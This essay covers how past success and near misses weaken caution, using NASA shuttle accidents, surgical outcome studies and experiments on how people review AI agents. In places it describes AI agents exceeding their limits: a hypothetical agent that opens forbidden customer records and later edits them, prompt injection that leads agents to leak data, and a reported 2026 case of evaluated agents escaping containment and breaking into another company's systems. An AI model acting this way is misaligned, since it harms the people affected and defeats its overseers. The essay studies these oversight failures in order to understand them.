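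The aftermath fits the theory better, because Starbuck and Milliken expected fine-tuning to continue until a serious failure. NASA cancelled a lander planned for 2001, then spent about $800 million on the two rovers that reached Mars in 2004.

### Rocket launches and heart operations

A single programme can't show which of Starbuck and Milliken's three theories is usually right. Researchers have tried to find out from long records of successes and failures.

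*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) covered more than 4,600 attempts to reach orbit by companies and government programmes in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. Of these, 426 failed. Madsen and Desai estimated how the chance of failure on each launch varied with the organization's number of past successes and failures. Organizations with more past failures were less likely to fail again. Past successes made little difference, although the researchers told the University of Colorado Denver that success might teach more in other settings.

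According to strategy+business, they also estimated that organizations still had 89% of what they had learned from failure a year later, but only 34% of what they had learned from success. If those rates held, about 70% of the knowledge from a failure would remain after three years, and about 4% of the knowledge from a success.

Even at the slower rate, organizations eventually lose the lessons of a disaster. After Challenger, NASA enlarged its safety staff and raised their status. UT News' *On Challenger Anniversary We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016) describes how this learning faded as the agency became more concerned with deadlines and launch delays. Columbia broke up 17 years and 87 successful missions after Challenger. An organization losing 11% of its knowledge a year would have had about 14% left by then.

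The launch study doesn't quite show that success makes organizations careless. If past successes have no effect on the next launch, organizations don't learn from them but aren't harmed by them either. The magazine strategy+business goes further and suggests that successful organizations may become complacent and prone to mishaps. To establish that, a study would have to find that success made later failures more likely, or measure the organizations' checks directly.

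Individuals may learn differently. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino studied 71 surgeons in Massachusetts learning to perform heart bypass operations without stopping the heart. They examined 6,516 operations between 1999 and 2009 and counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital, which happened in about 3% of cases. They adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, lasting differences between surgeons and hospitals, and general improvement over time.

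The surgeons learned from their own successes. Each of a surgeon's earlier patients who survived was associated with 0.7% lower odds of death for the next patient, and each who died with about 19% higher odds. Each death among other surgeons' patients at the same hospital was associated with about 3.5% lower odds, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

KC and colleagues explain this with the self-serving habit described above. A surgeon who blames a death on bad luck sees no reason to change anything, but readily assumes that a colleague's patient died because of something the colleague did. The data can't confirm this explanation because they don't record what the surgeons thought. A surgeon's own failures became more useful as successes accumulated. On the paper's estimates, a further death would stop predicting worse results after about 275 successful operations, but the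 average surgeon in the study performed only 92 operations in all.

These results complicate the idea that success makes people careless. Surgeons improved with success, perhaps partly because believing in their own ability kept them working at it. But with a death rate of 3%, practice regularly shows surgeons what goes wrong. Practice teaches almost nothing about a failure that happens once in 100,000 cases, and there the same flattering belief could do harm without improving anything.

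Gino's involvement in the surgeon study is a reason for caution. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four papers. She denies the misconduct, and the surgeon study was not one of the four papers.

### The same pattern in random numbers

Most of this research uses a statistical method that can indicate learning where there is none, as Victor Bennett and Jason Snyder showed in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*.

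Suppose a machine fails at random 1% of the time and cannot learn. If its attempts are grouped by how many failures came before them, each group is a run of successes that ends in a failure, so the failure comes when the count of past successes is highest in that group. A statistical model that compares attempts with the same number of past failures will therefore estimate that successes make failure more likely. Because the machine does not get worse over the whole series, the model will offset this with an estimate that past failures make failure less likely.

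In one of Bennett and Snyder's simulated series of 1,000 attempts, each failure appeared to reduce the chance of another by three percentage points, although the true chance of failure was only one percent. Significance tests also don't work properly on running totals of this kind. A test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one about half the time.

Bennett and Snyder then applied the method to 41,704 real liver transplants and found apparently strong evidence that hospitals learned from deaths. When they replaced the real deaths with random ones, the apparent learning was twice as large.

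Their alternative counts only recent failures. In simulations, this method correctly distinguished data with learning from data without it. They applied it to more than 111,000 liver transplants at 154 centres. After a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre was about 70% more likely to die that soon too, though the estimate was imprecise. Earlier deaths had no clear effect. *The effect of failure on performance over time* (Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos, 2020) also found that recent failures harmed results in cardiac surgery, but less so when team members knew one another well.

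| Data and method | More past successes | More past failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, usual method | Results seem to get worse | Results seem to improve |
| Liver transplants, usual method | Results seem to get worse | Results seem to improve |
| Rocket launches, usual method | Little effect | Results improve |
| Heart surgeons, usual method | Results improve | Results get worse |
| Liver transplants, recent failures only | Not tested | Worse after the latest failure, otherwise no clear effect |

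This problem affects the launch study most. The study found that organizations learn from failure, but its method tends to produce that result even from random numbers, and the figures of 89% and 34% come from an extension of the same model. Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyse the launches, and they say the details of each study may reduce the problem. Someone would have to repeat the analysis with a better method before readers could rely much on the result.

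The results on surgeons' own patients hold up better, because the flaw would make success look harmful and failure look helpful, and KC and colleagues found the reverse. The significance tests may still overstate how certain this is. In surgery generally, deaths that follow deaths also have a simpler explanation. A hospital may go through a bad period because of tired staff or unusually sick patients, which would produce several deaths close together whether or not anyone learned anything. KC and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such changes.

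Field studies of organizations have mostly found little learning from failure. Bennett and Snyder cite the management scholar Amy Edmondson, whom executives usually told that 2% to 5% of the failures in their organizations deserved blame, but that people treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. As a result, many failures go unreported. When the journal Strategy Science gave Bennett and Snyder's article its best paper award in 2026, the award committee commented that, without the better methods, fieldwork is more informative on this question than large datasets, and that the same flaw may affect research on mergers, alliances and managers' careers.

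The claim that success erodes caution can hold even if organizations learn little from failure, because it depends on successful organizations changing how they look for problems. Audia, Locke and Smith (2000), in *The Paradox of Success*, come closest to measuring that change. They followed American airlines and trucking companies over ten years that included a radical change in their business environment. The more successful companies had been, the more they kept to their old strategies after the change, and this hurt their performance. In a laboratory study, they found some of the reasons. People who had done well were more satisfied and more confident that their strategy was right, and they sought less information from critics.

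That last result is the most relevant to oversight, since a reviewer or safety team acts as a kind of critic. Still, Audia and colleagues studied business strategy, not safety checks, and none of the studies described here followed organizations that had adopted AI. The airlines and truckers did well with their old strategies until conditions changed. Conditions may change more often for AI users, because a supplier can replace the model behind a successful system several times a year.

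## How near misses come to count as successes

When an organization sorts its results into successes and failures, people tend to count a near miss as a success if the spacecraft came home or the software finished the job. An event that should have been a warning then becomes part of the record that makes them feel safe.

Suppose a company forbids its AI agent to open live customer records. The agent opens a few anyway, and nothing bad happens. Engineers investigate, conclude that reading the records is harmless, and add it to the list of acceptable behaviour. When the agent later edits a record, they compare the edit with reading, which they already allow, rather than with the original ban, so it looks like a small step. This is called normalization of deviance, and the best-known evidence for it comes from two space shuttle accidents.

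### The seals on Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Each of the shuttle's boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers expected no damage to the rings, but gas eroded one of them on the second shuttle flight, in 1981.

Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, regards the response to that first erosion as the critical decision. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, thought they had found the cause and fixed it, and the next flight showed no damage. Their tests also indicated that the second ring would seal the joint if the first failed. They therefore classed the problem as an acceptable risk. Over the next few years they accepted more and more damage, supporting each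 decision with more sophisticated tests.

In *NASA Cultures*, part of a NASA history of spaceflight, Vaughan describes three ways later warnings lost their force. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none. Others were weak, because they came from conditions that seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually damage became so frequent that it was a routine signal, which engineers took as evidence that the boosters were working as predicted.

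A launch in January 1985 produced one of the weak signals. The shuttle had sat on the pad for three nights of unprecedented cold, and engineers later found that hot gas had eroded the first ring and reached the second. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), they reasoned that the second ring was undamaged and that Florida was unlikely to be so cold again. They knew they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but the work had low priority because NASA officially considered the danger small. In the month before Challenger's last launch, NASA marked the problem closed in its reporting system.

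On 27 January 1986, the forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was colder than for any previous shuttle launch. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F, that of the coldest launch so far, which had also seen the worst damage to the booster seals. The company had never before recommended against a launch. Thirty-four people in three places discussed the recommendation by telephone. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and some of the data contradicted the 53-degree limit.

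Engineers normally had to prove that a launch was safe, but that night NASA's managers wanted proof that it was unsafe. With good data, the two rules would probably have led to the same decision. Without good data, the shuttle could launch only under the second rule. The engineers lacked the data largely because the earlier decisions had made the tests seem unimportant.

Thiokol's staff left the call to talk privately. Four managers reversed the recommendation without including the engineers. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. Vaughan found that people at the other two sites didn't know Thiokol's engineers still objected, and that the engineers didn't know that many people at those sites agreed with them and were preparing to cancel the launch. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became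 a Case Study*.

### The foam on Columbia

Foam insulation was not supposed to come off the shuttle's fuel tank. But NASA had expected to replace some of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles after every flight, so when foam damaged tiles on the first mission, managers treated the damage as a maintenance issue. Later they classed foam strikes as "in-family", meaning within previous experience. The accident board compares this experience to an "elastic waistband", because each new strike widened the range of what counted as in-family, so that a larger strike could also fall within it.

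The foam that hit Columbia came from a ramp on the left side of the tank's front attachment. NASA's list of the board's findings gives seven known foam losses from this ramp in 72 missions with usable pictures. The agency had missed some of these losses at the time. The other six did no serious harm. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, six harmless losses can't rule out a 39% chance that the next would be fatal.

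The sixth loss, from Atlantis in October 2002, was the largest foam strike up to that point. Managers had recorded the earlier losses they knew about as in-flight anomalies, but they gave this one the lower status of an "action" item. They set a deadline for a remedy that fell after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. Nobody tested what such a piece of foam would do to the front edge of a wing.

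About 82 seconds into Columbia's launch in January 2003, foam struck that part of the wing. Engineers had 16 days before re-entry and asked for satellite pictures of the damage. Managers told them to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures but didn't explain how. Only the pictures could have shown how bad the damage was, so the engineers were in much the same position as Thiokol's. They also described their analysis of the strike as incomplete and uncertain, but a manager left out the uncertainties when summarizing it aloud for the team in charge of the mission.

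The resemblance between the two accidents is slightly weaker evidence than it appears. Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the board's report that compares them, so the same person identified the pattern both times. One important difference between the histories is that worried engineers wrote a series of memos about the O-rings before Challenger, but the board found no such series about the foam. In that sense, normalization had gone further before Columbia.

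Past success contributed to both accidents. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticized NASA's "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices", and Vaughan adds that safe landings helped justify cuts in safety staff. Production pressure contributed too, since NASA had to meet a deadline for the International Space Station. But pressure alone doesn't explain which problems NASA tolerated. In the same years it halted launches, sometimes for months, to deal with faulty wiring, a cracked fuel duct and cracks in a strut assembly. Managers accepted delays for problems they thought could destroy a shuttle, but they had concluded from the record of safe landings that O-ring and foam problems could not.

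### Were the managers gambling?

Those delays are also some of the best evidence against a popular view that managers knew the danger and launched Challenger anyway to keep to the schedule. Managers willing to risk a crew's lives for the schedule would have had just as much reason to ignore the cracked fuel duct.

Vaughan at first shared the popular view of the Challenger disaster. She told Columbia Magazine that the official investigation had made it look like the work of "amoral, calculating managers". Her paper *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes the "amoral calculator" as a decision-maker who breaks a rule when the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. She changed her mind after studying the archives, which included more than 9,000 pages of interviews. In *Risk in the rules*, she told Times Higher Education that the apparent violations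 were "completely consistent with NASA rules". The engineers had tested, documented and argued over each decision to accept damage.

Feynman compared the shuttle launches to Russian roulette. The accident board replied that the comparison can only be made in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may kill. NASA's staff assessed one launch at a time and believed each was safe.

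Allinson objects in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* that Vaughan reduces the launch decision to administrators routinely following bureaucratic habits. Her account does seem stronger for the years of drift than for the night before the launch, when the managers heard an explicit warning from the company that had built the boosters. Even then, they seem to have believed the engineers' case was weak, and the errors in the charts gave them some reason to. The accident board blamed the system but also insisted that individuals are accountable for what they do.

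The disagreement affects what might prevent the next accident. Punishment could deter managers who knowingly gamble, but it would do little to stop people who sincerely believe a launch is safe. Those people need someone to compare the latest anomaly with the original standard.

### Near misses in the laboratory

Historical cases can't show whether a near miss by itself makes people take more risk, so Dillon and Tinsley tested this with experiments. In the first, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one who had failed. The NASA staff evidently did this too, despite their knowledge of spaceflight.

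In a second set of experiments, participants made choices themselves. In one, they directed a vehicle from day to day, using estimates of the damage its wheels might suffer. Dillon and Tinsley's supplementary material shows that only one group read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. As in the gambling experiment Erev describes, knowing the odds may not be enough to keep people careful.

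Some reassurance after a near miss is reasonable, because a defence that has just worked is more likely to be a good one. But the near miss is also evidence of how often the system will need that defence. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a main seal fails once in 1,000 flights, and think there is a 1% chance that it fails once in ten. They think it equally likely that the backup fails 1% of the time or 50% of the time. The risk of disaster is then about 1 in 2,000 per flight. If the main seal fails and the backup holds, the engineers should now think the backup's lower failure rate is about twice as likely as the higher one, and the main seal's two possible failure rates are about equally likely. Their estimate of the risk should rise to roughly 1 in 110 per flight, or 17 times what it was before, whereas someone who recorded only that the flight succeeded would have lowered the estimate.

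Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. They studied people with different levels of experience in several hazardous situations, including hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves.

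Suppose a few trees happen to stop a mudslide just above a house. From the same facts, the owner may conclude that the house is in a safe place or that only the trees saved it. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the near miss resilient on the first reading and vulnerable on the second. The cold launch of January 1985 could also be read either way, since the second O-ring had held but hot gas had reached it.

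Real near misses do not always make people careless. Dillon cites a study of Hurricane Bertha, which led people in South Carolina to evacuate in 1996 but struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave. The experiments tested individuals, and Dillon says it remains unknown which interpretation a group adopts when its members disagree. This matters here because groups made the decisions about the O-rings and the foam.

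### When nobody has attacked yet

In December 2025, Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents, warning that companies were skipping human review. His main concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that an AI system will read. An agent that can send emails or run programs may then carry out the attacker's instructions. Willison quotes Rehberger's argument that companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

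The mistake is easier to make with attackers than with O-rings, because hot gas tested the seals on every flight, whereas an attacker may not have tried yet. Suppose an agent has read 100,000 web pages without incident, but only three of them contained hidden instructions. The record then includes only three trials of the agent's resistance to attack, and the upper bound on the chance that the next attack succeeds is 63%. If none of the pages contained an attack, the record provides no evidence of how well the agent would resist one.

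AI agents also produce near misses that people can interpret in either of Dillon's ways. Suppose an agent obeys a hidden instruction to email out a customer list, but a filter blocks the message. The security team can report that its defences worked, which makes it easier to give the agent more access. It can also report that the agent did what the attacker wanted and that a single filter prevented a leak, which makes expanding access harder.

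Willison noted in December 2025 that no headline-grabbing case of prompt injection had yet caused real economic harm, and wondered whether anyone would care until one did. Barkett and colleagues point to a serious incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating combined several security flaws to escape their containment and broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

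The break-in bears out part of Rehberger's warning. Agents damaged another company's security, and the measures meant to contain them were too weak. But the agents were not following an outside attacker's hidden instructions, so this was not the prompt injection disaster Willison had in mind. The break-in alone also does not show that OpenAI had normalized anything. Showing that would require evidence of earlier warnings, such as smaller escapes, and of how the company classified them.

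### The organizations that got away with it

Accident researchers mostly study organizations that have had accidents. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen spent seven years studying near misses in dozens of companies and at NASA. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019) quotes their conclusion that several near misses came before every disaster and business crisis they studied, and that people ignored or misread most of these near misses.

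If most organizations ignore near misses, investigators will find ignored near misses before most disasters, even if ignoring them makes no difference. Suppose 950 of 1,000 organizations live with unexplained anomalies and the other 50 investigate every one. If disasters strike 20 organizations at random, an average of 19 will be in the larger group, and an investigator who studies only the disasters will find ignored warnings in about 95% of them. The investigator would also need to count the organizations that had no disaster to see that the average disaster rate is 2% in both groups.

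Hindsight makes this worse, because an investigator who knows that an O-ring destroyed Challenger can go straight to the memos about O-rings. In 1985 those memos were among papers about many other problems, since the shuttle had anomalies on every mission and most of them never hurt anyone. Vaughan tried to correct for hindsight by reconstructing what the engineers knew at each launch. That helps explain why their decisions made sense to them, but it can't show how often similar decisions end in disaster. Barkett and colleagues concede that their own cases can't show this either. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization in the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries. If normalization is so widespread, it must also be common in organizations that never have a disaster.

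Vaughan has compared NASA with American air traffic control, which avoided catastrophe although it was also short of money and under pressure to keep to a schedule. In 2004, controllers from Boston and Manchester, New Hampshire, moved into a large new control room with unfamiliar automated equipment, where they could no longer hear one another properly. A group of controllers and managers redivided the airspace and had the room rebuilt. Vaughan attributes the difference from NASA largely to the controllers' power to challenge decisions. They had a union and, since the 1990s, a legal right to help design new technology.

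The comparison shows that scarce money and tight schedules do not have to end in disaster. We learn less from it about drift, because the controllers corrected their problems instead of getting used to them. Vaughan also knew the outcomes when she chose the two cases. The cases differ in other ways too, since controllers direct standard aircraft thousands of times a day, while NASA was flying an experimental vehicle a few times a year.

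A better study would choose its organizations before anyone knew which would have accidents. It would count departures from a written standard for each organization, so that researchers did not have to decide afterwards what should have looked alarming. The people counting should not know the outcomes. The study would also have to compare organizations that drifted with others that did not, despite similar hazards, workloads and production pressure.

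The main obstacle is that disasters are rare. If drift doubled the chance of a major accident from 1% to 2% a year, researchers would need to observe about 2,300 organization-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 organizations in each group, that would take more than a century.

Comparing anomalies within one organization would be quicker. Researchers could take every anomaly that NASA had accepted by a certain date, including the forgotten ones, and count how many later got worse. AI companies could do this even faster, because their agents take millions of actions and leave detailed logs. In January, a company could list every departure from its rules that it had decided to tolerate, then check in June which ones had led to something more serious.

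## How people who review AI work stop checking it

A company can list only the departures that somebody notices, and the person who reviews the system's work is usually responsible for noticing them. Reviewing is dull because most of a good AI system's work is fine, and it gets duller as the system improves.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that experts as well as beginners show automation complacency when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow a system's bad advice or overlook a problem the system failed to point out. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, and teams were susceptible too. A company therefore can't rely on reminding its reviewers to be careful, and adding more reviewers may not be enough either.

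A lawyer who answers email while an AI system checks a contract is probably using her time well on most days, but she can't know in advance which contract will need her attention.

### Why people miss rare faults

Reviewers miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, even if they have nothing else to do. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly by asking people to search images for a target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when only 10% of the images or fewer contain one. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* points out that drivers, too, are more likely to miss a road hazard when hazards are rare.

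People may miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) concluded this in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, after 60 people searched for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time. People may also demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined earlier experiments to study this shift in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. The shift can affect even an attentive reviewer, and it is partly reasonable.

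Suppose a reviewer gives every request from an AI agent a score for how suspicious it looks. Safe requests score 0 on average and dangerous ones 2, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. A request with score x is then e^(2x − 2) times as likely to come from the dangerous group as from the safe one, before allowing for how rare danger is. If a share p of all requests is dangerous, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should stop every request that scores above

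x = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p)

| Share of requests that are dangerous | Best threshold | Dangerous requests missed | Safe requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling safe requests from dangerous ones in every row. The misses reach 90% because, under this rule, a missed disaster counts as no worse than a needless delay. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold in the last row returns to 1.0. In 1,000 requests, the reviewer would then catch about eight of the ten dangerous ones and needlessly stop about 157 safe ones. A manager who sees the 157 delays but not the disasters the reviewer prevented will probably ask for fewer delays.

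These two explanations predict different responses to an obviously dangerous request. A reviewer with a high threshold should still stop it, because its score would be far above any sensible threshold, while a reviewer who isn't reading will let it through.

### One dangerous command per session

In an August 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work with its programming agent, Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one ordinary permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

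The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated check, in which an AI model reviews an action before the agent takes it, caught 89% overall and did equally well throughout the session.

| Out of 100 dangerous commands | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| People, early in a session | 17 | 83 |
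| People, after 50 or more requests | 5 | 95 |
| People, all sessions | 14 | 86 |
| Automated check | 89 | 11 |
| Automated check and people together | 90 | 10 |

Approval fatigue explains only a small part of these misses. The catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, so fatigue accounts for at most 12 extra misses in every 100 commands. People missed 83 in every 100 before they had much time to get tired, and many of them may have arrived with the habit of approving without reading. The fall may also partly reflect which testers reached a fiftieth request, since people who approve everything get there sooner.

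The last row of the table comes from the cases where a person and the automated check disagreed. The check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. That is about 5%, a lower rate than for dangerous commands in general. A second reviewer adds less than expected when the same cases are hard for both.

The testers worked in a test environment, on code that wasn't theirs, with no customer data to lose, which may have made them careless. But people often try harder when they know someone is evaluating them, so it's unclear which way the setting biased the result. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, in an announcement that made the automated check the default for many customers.

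An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a worse result for the automated check, which missed 17% (about nine) of 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real work at the company. Employees had refused some of these actions themselves, so human reviewers do sometimes catch dangerous actions. The post concedes that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression".

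Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages describe only flagged sessions.

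### Approving in advance

The same users refuse 3% of the agent's permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A permission request may be the fortieth that afternoon, whereas a plan arrives once and describes the user's own project. Plans also give people more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't reflect attention alone. Still, the refusal rate for plans makes it unlikely that these users simply approve whatever is on the screen.

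Many users have set the agent to ask for approval less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands automatically, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. For example, a user who is tired of approving harmless Python scripts may allow all Python scripts, including one that deletes a database. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

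This is drift on a small scale. Each rule removes a question that the user has already answered many times, and nothing bad follows. A user with approval fatigue still sees each request and might read it, but an automatic rule removes that chance and stays in force after the user has forgotten writing it.

### Whether a failure restores attention

If success makes people stop checking, a failure might make them start again. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews about this with 12 regular AI users. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became more careful again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

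The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short tasks each, in two rounds of three, with an AI agent to write the code. In each round, one piece of code was correct, one failed the supplied tests, and one had a defect that the tests did not detect. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results and missed the other 43. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the required tests, but much of it could not have exposed the problem. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the bill should then come to zero. In five cases, they produced evidence of the defect but misread it. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated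 their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

The order of the tasks seemed to matter. The programmers fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct piece of code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that a failure makes people check more carefully only briefly, and that a single success is enough to weaken the effect.

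The evidence for this is weaker than the contrast between 50% and 9% makes it seem. The 11 cases came from only six people. Programmers who had not yet had a visible failure in that round fixed about 39% of hidden defects, so the 50% is only 11 percentage points higher, which could easily be chance. The 9% is too low for the theory, because if the effect of a failure had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, and people fixed 8% of the defects in the hardest and 75% in the easiest, though the difference between 50% and 9% remained after adjusting for this.

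Showing the programmers how their first three solutions had done may have worked better. After the researchers did this between the two rounds, the share of hidden defects the programmers fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the increase. When tests catch a failure, people can conclude that the tests are working, much as NASA's engineers were reassured when the second O-ring held. That conclusion is harder to draw for people who learn that a defect got past their own review.

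### Lost vigilance or better-aimed supervision

Both of these experiments lasted a single session. Anthropic's usage study of February 2026 shows how supervision varies with experience over months. New users gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from start to stop), compared with 5% for new users.

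Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The permission study partly supports this interpretation. If people catch only 14% of dangerous commands when they approve them one at a time, a user loses little by watching the whole job instead.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the interruptions less weight, noting that even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90% of turns. The rise may also be partly due to users switching approvals off, since they can then stop the agent only by interrupting it, not by refusing an action. If each turn contained five requests for approval and a user refused 3% of requests, about 14% of turns would include a refusal. If that user then switched approvals off and interrupted 9% of turns, they would be interrupting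 more but stopping the agent less often.

Data from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models also fit lost vigilance better than well-aimed supervision. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, whereas well-aimed supervision would presumably involve people more often in complex tasks. Anthropic says that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many, and that experienced users may be giving the agents harder work. Complex tasks are also not necessarily the dangerous ones.

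The figures also come from different people. The study counted only users who had joined since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February averaged about five a day. People that enthusiastic may have trusted the agent from the start.

Both accounts could easily be true of the same person. After hundreds of sessions, a programmer probably gets quicker at seeing that the agent has misunderstood the job, because that happens often enough to learn from, but gets almost no practice at spotting a destructive command in the middle of good work. Spotting such commands matters more for tail risk, and neither study measured how well experienced users do it. Testing this would require planting dangerous actions in sessions where experienced users watch the agent instead of approving its requests.

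Long use of AI may also weaken the knowledge people need to check it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use people's approvals to train later models, in which case carelessly approving a bad action also teaches the model that the action was acceptable.

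Their position paper takes much of its evidence from older kinds of automation. *Looks Fine to Me* offers a little support from programming. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If using agents slowly erodes programming skill, people may get worse at catching defects even as they gain experience with agents.

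### The operator in the Uber test car

Other people set the conditions under which reviewers work. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over in such cases. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at her phone during the trip and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the collision.

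Until late 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to supervise the driving and one to record how the system performed. It then cut the crew to one. A colleague in the next seat can also watch the road, and makes it much harder for the supervisor to look at a phone. Uber seems to have thought of the second person as a data recorder, and so not to have seen that it was removing a safety check.

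The safety board gave the operator's inattention as the immediate cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little to prevent automation complacency. It traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Cameras in Uber's cars would have shown operators using their phones, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. The board thought removing the second operator had made this lack of supervision worse. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, which left one person as the last safeguard.

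No spectacular success came before the cut. Days after the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to travel 13 miles between interventions by their operators, while Waymo's cars in California averaged about 5,600. Production pressure explains Uber's decision better than success does, because the company was far behind and wanted to do more testing. The operator's behaviour is closer to what research on complacency would predict, since a car that often needs small corrections can still go thousands of miles without meeting a pedestrian it fails to identify.

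Uber put two people back in its cars when it resumed testing in December 2018. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Companies that have given up on routine approval

By 2026, some large technology companies were saying openly that routine human approval doesn't work. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president in Amazon's security division, compared approving an AI agent's actions to responding to alarms in an emergency room. A new nurse responds to every alarm, but becomes less careful after weeks of false ones, and eventually somebody misses a real emergency. Approvers also start well, he said, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports similar views at Google and Microsoft. IBM has warned that keeping a human in the loop can amount to "liability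 laundering", presumably because the last person to click "approve" gets the blame, much as the convicted Uber operator did.

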